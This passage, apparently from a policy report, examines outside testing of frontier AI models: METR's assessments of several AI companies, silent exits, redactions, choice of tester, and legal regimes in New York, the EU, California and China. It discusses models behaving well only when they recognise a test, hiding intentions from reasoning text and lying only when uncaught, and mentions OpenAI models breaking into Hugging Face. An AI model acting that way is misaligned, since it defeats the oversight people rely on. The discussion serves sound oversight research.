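METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, along with unpublished information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them.

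METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report on the industry. The companies decided which unpublished information METR could disclose. They received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it, whereas earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR designed the exercise to recur periodically, whether or not a company had just released a model, so a participant couldn't keep a powerful model out of the exercise simply by never releasing it.

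METR, however, let each company exit silently at any point until the company approved the disclosure of its information. Because the private reports came first, a company could apparently read METR's conclusions about it and then withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part. In NIST's face recognition tests, a developer loses that option before NIST measures the software's accuracy.

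Suppose six companies start such an exercise and the tester privately finds a serious problem at two of them. If those two leave, the public reads about four companies without a serious problem, although a third of the original six have one. A reader who knew that six had started could work out that the share was between zero and a third. Without that number, the reader can't calculate even the worst case. Unravelling can't help either, because readers who don't know that any companies left can't be suspicious of their silence.

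METR hasn't reported that any company left the pilot, but under the pilot's terms it would not have reported a departure. Outsiders are also unlikely to learn of one from METR's staff. According to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026), only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know which developer they are working with, and they discuss such work by codename.

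Secrecy of this kind can also make readers suspect companies that did nothing wrong. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with five companies: the four in the report and Amazon. That is not evidence that Amazon left the project described in the report, because METR gives no date for Amazon's pilot, which may have been separate.

A silent exit does harm when it lets a company that would have taken part anyway suppress a bad result. The public loses nothing when a company joins and then leaves if it would otherwise have been too nervous to take part. METR could keep most of the benefit of allowing silent exits by publishing the number of companies that started, without their names. Readers would then know whether the record was incomplete, although with so few frontier developers, they might guess who had left.

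### What METR held back

METR was unusually open about its own position. It depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and METR acknowledged that this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions along the way:

- It set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to a redaction.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
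- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

A careful tester would leave out an indefensible claim anyway. The risk is that a tester will remove weak claims that are unflattering to the developer but keep equally weak flattering ones. METR stands by its conclusions, and only someone who had read the private reports could check whether it did this.

The decision to avoid comparisons has a clearer effect. Together with the companies' option to have METR anonymise their information, it makes the report of little use to a customer who wants to know which of the four is most careful. These terms probably also made companies less afraid to take part. The aliases in the Department of Homeland Security's rallies probably had both effects.

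METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and it did not mark where. The lack of a warning therefore meant only that METR thought nothing crucial was missing.

### Levels of access

Outside testers' access ranges from an ordinary customer account to on-site work at the developer's office. Each higher level of access can reveal problems that the one below it would miss.

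| What the tester gets | What the tester can find out | What the tester may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the system treats its customers | What the model can do if someone gets around the safeguards |
| The model without its safeguards | What it can do when nothing blocks it | Whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test |
| The model's reasoning text | Some of how it arrived at an action | Whether training taught it to leave bad intentions out of that text |
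| Internal documents and data | Whether the company's public claims match its own evidence | Whatever nobody wrote down or the company left out |
| Staff, offices and internal tools | How the company works from day to day | Whatever the company still declines to show |

Participants in the pilot gave METR raw reasoning text, which is what a model writes while it works through a problem, before answering.

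Access to internal documents also varies. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, so METR could see exactly what the public would not. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it acknowledged that a developer trying to game the review could have succeeded. For a similar review in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

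A reviewer who compares two versions of a document can assess the cuts made between them, but not evidence that was left out of both. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests of its models' research ability and a survey about how its models were used. METR saw some of this material but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

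### What a short or shallow test misses

Rare failures may not occur during a short test. Suppose an AI agent does something harmful once in every 1,000 tasks. A tester with time for 500 tasks has a 39 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and one with time for 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. A tester who sees no failures in 500 tasks can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.6 percent. If the company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, there could still be up to about 600 failures a day.

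METR's exercises have varied a lot in length. One METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in March 2026, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety research group, later spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring. The longer assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. That is a serious effort but still a limited one, and the company may have changed its models several times in the meantime.

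More time doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it knows that someone is testing it. Suppose a model recognises four tests in five and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it believes a task is real. The tester will measure a failure rate of 2 percent, however many tests it runs, while the rate in ordinary use is 10 percent. A tester who could read the model's reasoning might notice remarks such as "this looks like a test", set those runs aside, and get the right figure from the rest, but only if the model writes down its suspicion.

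Access to earlier versions of a model can matter just as much. If a model openly lies to its users halfway through training and the developer trains it until the lying stops, the finished model might have become honest, or it might have learned to lie only when nobody will catch it. An outside tester who receives only the finished model has no reason to ask which happened. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR therefore wants evaluators to examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of something worse. Apollo Research argues for embedding evaluators inside companies for longer periods partly because of the same problem.

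Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what deeper access can reveal. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

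The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could just as easily have assumed a factor of 1.3, and the difference matters because Anthropic used the acceleration of research as a warning sign. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. It could publish that disagreement only because it had seen the private version.

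The choice of models can also hide a trend. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. Including newer internal models makes that argument much harder to sustain and raises the estimated speed-up on one capability index from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

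### Vetoes and redactions

In its first work with AI companies, METR studied early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR asked people not to call this work an audit.

Later terms varied even between reviews of the same document. METR's *Updates* page lists two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic could veto the first, which covered misalignment in high-stakes settings and appeared on 20 October. The second covered automated research and appeared on 5 November. Anthropic could redact unpublished information from it, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

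A veto distorts the record much as a silent exit does. Readers see only the reviews the company allowed, so a run of mild verdicts might mean that it blocked the harsh ones. Anthropic didn't block the 20 October review, but a reader who wants to know how often reviewers approve of Anthropic's reasoning also needs to know about any reviews it did block.

Redaction has a different effect if the tester has seen all the evidence and can freely publish its conclusion. The conclusion then reflects both favorable and unfavorable evidence, but readers lose the ability to check it.

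They lost much of that ability in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the second review. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It interviewed about fifteen staff and saw internal data on training, computing power, benchmark scores and forecasts. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

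METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The evidence it could not discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The published data alone don't establish that figure. Bot Mutiny reports that different ways of analysing the main benchmark measure give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR settled on a figure near two after seeing evidence that its readers can't see. It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might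 have reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep its confidential information from helping other developers move faster. That is a credible reason to hide a method that makes training more efficient, and it is a safety reason as well as a commercial one if faster competitors would make AI more dangerous. But this explanation is hard for outsiders to test. METR noted that it could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

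The finding of rapid acceleration also supported Anthropic's public position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and had called on the industry to slow down. The episode therefore doesn't show how Anthropic would have used its redaction rights against a conclusion it disliked, although METR's view that models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold was unflattering.

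Anthropic also changed the scope of the assessment midway through, dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was probably not suppressing a METR finding, but it presumably knew its own figures. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR could disclose it, much as a drug trial's registry entry can reveal that an article has left out a planned outcome.

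Before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the public needs to see the evidence itself. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An accountant can sign off a company's books in a few lines because accountants agree on how to check them. No agreed method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so a bare verdict from someone evaluating AI is worth less. Mowshowitz would also have liked fewer redactions, but accepted them if the alternative was no report.

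That trade-off seems reasonable for a first assessment of this depth, but less so as a permanent arrangement. A second evaluator with the same access could reach its own conclusion from the hidden evidence. If the two agreed, the public would have more reason to trust both, without Anthropic having to publish any more of its secrets.

### Who took part from August to October?

METR lists a second risk assessment exercise, dated August to October 2026, after the pilot in February and March. Anthropic is the only company whose participation the public record clearly supports. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, which matches the listed dates, but the list names no companies.

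In October, METR also published its work on OpenAI's monitoring. It covered the system as it existed on or before 21 July, so it doesn't show that OpenAI joined the later exercise. It is also unclear whether Google or Meta returned.

METR had tentatively planned to repeat something like the pilot in late 2026. If Anthropic was the only company that took part, the other three may have declined, or METR may have chosen to study one company in depth. A list of the companies METR invited and which of them accepted would let readers tell whether the others refused or METR changed its plan.

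### The developer chooses its tester

On 15 October, while the assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see the unpublished information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

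Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* for the French technology site Clubic, but it can require redactions. The November assessment shows how much redactions can remove even when the developer can't veto the conclusions.

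Anthropic also chose whom to invite. It is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. A developer's choice of tester can create a selection effect without any dishonesty. Suppose three honest evaluators would put the chance that a model causes serious harm at 1, 3 and 5 percent. If the developer invites only the first, the public sees an estimate of 1 percent, although the average of the three would have been 3 percent. The developer can cause this effect without seeing the results in advance if it has a fair idea of who tends to be lenient.

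Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many personal connections to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that independence rules for accountants would probably exclude METR from work on Anthropic.

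Money is a smaller problem. METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded mainly by donations, which it does not accept from employees of frontier AI companies. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. Companies do give it free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If METR upsets a company, it may lose access, whereas an ordinary auditor might lose a fee. METR can't do this kind of work at all without access, and it acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could lead to losing it.

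Personal ties can still affect what testers report. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. That is a sensible precaution against one person's bias, but it would do little about a sympathy that the whole team shared.

METR's published record is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of the survey that Anthropic relied on. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which suggests that at least one harsh verdict did not end the relationship. Readers can't tell from this published record how many other criticisms METR softened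 or left out.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor after an unwelcome report, while METR has access only because Anthropic chooses to allow it.

Common standards could limit how far developers can shop around for testers who accept restrictive terms. The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. If all respected testers refused to work below such a minimum, a developer could no longer get a credible evaluation on worse terms. It could still choose the most lenient tester that met the standard, unless someone else assigned the tester, for example by lot.

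## What would compulsory testing fix, and what choices would remain?

A law can remove any of a developer's choices, including the choice of tester. New York City tried something similar for hiring software with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. But it left one important choice in place, because employers mostly decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

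### A compulsory audit that few employers published

An employer in the city that uses covered software to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias. The employer must post the audit report on its website and tell applicants that software will assess them.

The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can report 0.75 and still comply with it.

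In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* reports that they found audit reports for 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants for 13. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is less informative about warehouses or restaurants.

The low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same program does not. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

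*Null Compliance* takes its title from the fact that outsiders can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is breaking the law or is exempt. Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit, so the share of covered employers that had done so was somewhere between about 5 percent, if all 391 used covered software, and 100 percent, if only those 18 did. The city keeps no central collection of audit reports that could help narrow this range.

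The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

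Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad audit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the people suing.

Employers and their auditors also keep much control over the terms of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An audit may leave out certain periods of historical data if the report discloses the omission.

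Enforcement depended on complaints, although applicants seldom know what software an employer uses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to an announcement of the findings reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). In those cases it could do little more than the students could. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has since promised to adopt most of the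 comptroller's recommendations.

### Europe's power to demand a model

The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator much more power to gather information. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, which would give readers a count of systems, something New York City never had.

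The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Article 92, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, lets it evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

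The developer must provide access and can be fined if it does not, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, covers the technical side of access and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the draft, access could extend to source code, model weights (the trained parameters) and the computers that run the model, according to the law firm CMS.

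The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

This removes more of a developer's choices than any agreement with CAISI or AISI. But the AI Office is allowed to test models, not required to, and no model has to pass an EU test before release. The office's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If every evaluation took as much work as METR's assessment of Anthropic, about 28 weeks of one person's time, 36 people could finish fewer than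 60 a year even if they did nothing else.

The office has started by asking developers for information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act does not require the office to publish the results of its evaluations, so a developer could be forced to undergo testing and the public might still learn nothing.

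A code of practice, finished in July 2025, deals with more routine testing. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their systemic-risk models. A developer can skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as evidence of a proper search.

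The second exception leaves public evidence, because outsiders can see whether a company issued a call. The first exception depends heavily on the developer's judgement that its new model is no more dangerous than the old one, which is one of the things an outside test would check. The developer also chooses the evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act.

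### California and New York State

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information about their safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the idea behind the law. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims.

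The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. For each new or substantially modified model, they must summarise their risk assessments and report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

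A company can comply with SB 53 by reporting that no outside evaluator was involved. Even that is useful, because most launch reports before the law didn't let readers tell whether no outside test had been done or one had been done in private. SB 53 requires large developers to say whether outside evaluators were involved, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules come close to meeting the conditions for Grossman's unravelling argument, which assumes that lying is illegal and that someone asks the question.

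Companies may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum European fine would be €1.5 billion.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, after amendments the governor negotiated when she signed it in December 2025. As in California, the developer decides whether to hire an outside tester and which one. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's, applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation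 and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies and report each year. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify*.

### China's assessment before launch

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment before launching a generative AI service to the public in mainland China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They must also file the service's algorithm with the authorities. In practice, these rules cover most public chatbots.

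The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Official guidance from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The company draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Regulators then review the filing and try out the service themselves. A company that launches without completing the process risks an order to suspend the service.

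Much of the test covers content that the government considers unacceptable, including political content, so a chatbot could pass without anyone measuring how well it can hack a company network. The rules also exempt organisations that develop models but don't offer them to the mainland public, which leaves out models a laboratory keeps for its own use.

Regulators publish the names of services that complete the process, but not their scores or the names of applicants that failed. If 100 services applied and 60 passed, the public would see only those 60. Customers can use the list to check which services have been approved, but they can't use it to work out how often Chinese developers build a chatbot that fails.

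### The White House Accord

No US national law requires outside tests of frontier models. Instead, six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to assess the same thing, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. None of the layers includes publishing those reports.

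President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation and mentions that laws might follow one day. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

In early December the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for their controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

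The deadlines are in a slightly odd order, since a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit against. More importantly, the standards are the company's own, so an auditor could correctly report that weak controls were working as intended.

### Which choices does each rule remove?

| Rule | Entry choice | Version choice | Terms of access | Publication choice | If a company refuses |
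|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer judges whether the law applies | Employer's software, but some data can be left out | Employer hires the auditor | Employer must post the report | Fines of $500 to $1,500 a day |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office decides | AI Office decides | AI Office sets them and can appoint experts | No duty to publish results | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible withdrawal |
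| EU code of practice | Signatories agree to outside tests, with two exceptions | Mostly the developer | Developer picks a qualified tester | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | Must show compliance with the Act another way |
| California, SB 53 | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Must report how far outsiders were involved | No penalty for having no outside test; up to $1 million for breaking other duties |
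| New York State, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Must publish its safety framework | As in California, but up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, generative AI rules | Compulsory before public launch | The service to be launched | Developer or its contractor tests; regulators check | Regulators list approved services only | No lawful launch; possible suspension |
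| White House Accord | Six companies volunteered | Developer decides | Developer hires the auditor | No duty to publish | No legal penalty |

No rule removes all four choices. The EU can decide what gets tested and by whom, but it doesn't have to tell the public. California requires companies to tell the public about external tests, but doesn't require them to have any.

A large American developer that sells in Europe is subject to both laws, but together they don't produce a full public record. California's reports cover the developer's own assessments, and the EU might not publish the results of its evaluations. A simple fix would be for the AI Office to publish a list of the models it has evaluated, even if it kept the findings confidential.

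### Avoiding a rule at its edges

Every compulsory test needs a rule about which systems it covers, and some developers will change their systems to avoid being covered. Exemptions distort the results most when developers can choose to qualify for them. Suppose a law covers all ten systems in the running example because they are all above a certain size. The developers of the two worst systems, which fail 20 and 39 percent of the time, shrink them to just below the limit. The eight systems still covered have an average failure rate of 5.1 percent, about half the true average of 10 percent for all ten.

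The EU and California both set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. This is easy to check, but it is an increasingly rough guide to what a model can do. A developer can get more ability from the same amount of training by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by letting a model spend more time on each question. The EU can partly correct for this because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The Commission could also look for a cluster of models just under the threshold, if it could get the figures. A developer whose model is above the threshold can seek an exemption by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk.

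California's revenue threshold leaves a different gap, because a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train one of the world's strongest models and have only the lighter duties.

**Internal use.** A developer's European duties mostly begin when it puts a model on the market. California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see them and no outsider has to test the models. The power to demand a model is of little use if the regulator doesn't know when to use it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI Act matters in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

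SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer first judges which changes are substantial. Ten small updates can add up to a large change without any one of them triggering a report. Version numbers don't reliably show how much a model has changed either, as was the case with GPT-5.5. A better trigger would be a measured change, such as a score increase above a set threshold on agreed tests since the last full evaluation.

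**Delayed and withheld launches.** A developer can launch first where the rules are lightest, like the employer that kept its hiring software out of New York City. Lawmakers sometimes want a launch delayed or withheld, because a dangerous model can't harm customers while it is off the market. But if a model faces a strict test at launch and little scrutiny before it, the developer has another reason to keep its strongest model for internal use, an option that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating.

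### Registering evaluations before they run

Requiring developers to register each test publicly before it begins would leave them free to choose their tests but make it harder to hide the ones that went badly. None of the rules in the table requires this. California's frameworks come closest, since a company publishes its general approach in advance and must explain material changes. A reader can compare a launch report with the framework, but a promise to "assess cyber risks" is too vague to show that a particular test is missing.

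Machine learning researchers have tried a stricter version in their own work. At a workshop at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, reviewers judged proposals before the researchers had run the experiments, so that a disappointing result would not keep a good study from being published. This worked for volunteers who wanted to publish, but a company that fears a bad score needs a different reason to register.

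Evaluators could make the entries. Before learning anything about the model, an evaluator would record that it had begun work and when it expected to report. Even without company names, such entries would have shown if any company had silently left METR's pilot in early 2026. Evaluators could adopt this rule through a common standard such as AEF-1.

Developers could also register plans without revealing them. A hash function, a standard cryptographic tool, turns any document into a short string of characters called a hash. Nobody can work out a detailed plan from its hash, but anyone who later sees the plan can check that the two match. A developer would publish the hash before a sensitive test, and the plan once revealing it was no longer dangerous.

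Suppose a developer registers the fingerprints of eight sealed plans, later reveals five of them, and reports a pass on each. Readers know that three results are missing, so the true pass rate is between 63 and 100 percent. The developer can't gain by registering many contradictory plans and revealing the one that fits its results, because every unopened plan counts as a missing result. The developer can still rehearse privately, so sealed plans work best when an outsider holds the test questions.

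Experience with drug trials suggests that someone also has to check the registry entries and act on them. Governments could do this as customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audits into public procurement, and a purchasing department could also refuse to consider any safety result that lacked a registration number dated before the test.

### The case against compulsion

One objection critics can raise to compulsory testing is that its cost weighs more heavily on small companies. If an evaluation costs a company $2 million in staff time and delay, that is 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 20 percent for a start-up with $10 million. A rule that applies to everybody could therefore protect the largest developers from competition. Exempting small companies solves this problem but leaves a gap in the record. A public subsidy for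 their tests would solve it without leaving that gap.

Voluntary schemes can also shut small companies out. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that, after the White House decided not to publish its testing framework, critics warned that Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start". A law requiring testing would be public, so start-ups could at least read it.

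A more serious objection is that the tests aren't good enough to be compulsory. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing, accept this in part. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. If lawmakers write today's tests into law, developers will train their models to pass them, and the tests may be worthless within a year.

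That is a good argument against fixing a particular test in law, but a weaker one against compulsory access. The EU Act requires a developer to open its model to the AI Office and lets the evaluators choose the tests, which they can change as the science improves. Testers also learn which tests work by running them, and they learn more from a full range of models than from only those whose developers volunteered.

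The concern about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because model weights are very valuable and every additional person with access could leak them. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's own offices. This would probably address most commercial worries, but it would not fully reassure a government that fears espionage. A regulator that copied weights to its own servers would also create a new target for thieves.

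Compulsion might also reduce what companies know about their own models. *Null Compliance* describes "deliberate ignorance", in which a firm avoids measuring something because the result could be used against it. A developer that has to publish a summary of every risk assessment has some reason to do fewer of them. The remedy is to require the assessment as well as its publication, and perhaps to limit courts' use of results that the developer disclosed promptly and acted on. New York City offered employers no such protection, which may help explain the unposted audits.

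Officials can also be wrong. Suppose one model in 20 is too dangerous to release, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10 percent of the others. Out of 100 models, the test will fail about four dangerous ones and nine or ten others. If a failed test automatically blocked a release, about 70 percent of the blocked models would have been safe enough to release.

These figures are a reason not to make release depend on a single test. A regulator could instead treat a failure as a reason for a second, different test, and let the company respond before making a decision. The EU's regulation gives companies a right to see the file and submit written observations in proceedings that could end in a fine. A regulator could also make testing compulsory but leave the release decision with the developer, as California does with its reports. The public would then get a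 more complete record, and an official's mistake would cause a developer only some embarrassment and time spent replying.

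## What would choosing tests at random add?

Even a regulator that can demand any model has too few testers to examine every version, so someone has to choose which ones to test. In a random audit, an organiser picks the system, the time of the test or the tester at random, so that the developer can't influence the choice.

### What a lottery can decide

Choosing systems at random removes developers' choice of whether to submit a system, provided that they can't refuse. If each version is listed separately, developers also can't substitute a better-behaved version for the one drawn. Any missing results are then missing completely at random, so readers have no reason to suspect a system because it wasn't tested, and developers have no reason to feel accused when theirs is drawn.

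Choosing test dates at random stops a developer from preparing for them. Suppose a company switches off its misuse monitoring 30 percent of the time to save money. It will turn the monitoring on for an announced visit. Testers who visit on a random day have a 30 percent chance of finding it off, and over four such visits they have a 76 percent chance of finding it off at least once. Random timing also limits the developer's choice of which version to submit, because testers get whatever version the company is using that day.

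Choosing the evaluator at random prevents the developer from hiring one it expects to be lenient. Suppose three honest evaluators would put a model's chance of causing serious harm at 1, 3 and 5 percent. With random selection, the developer gets the most lenient one only a third of the time, and over many tests the estimates average 3 percent. Letting each developer reject one evaluator would undo part of this, because developers would reject the strictest and the average would fall to 2 percent.

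Choosing tests at random doesn't prevent selective publication, because anyone with the right to suppress a result can still do so. Random audits therefore also need a rule requiring publication of the results, or at least of the fact that the test took place.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

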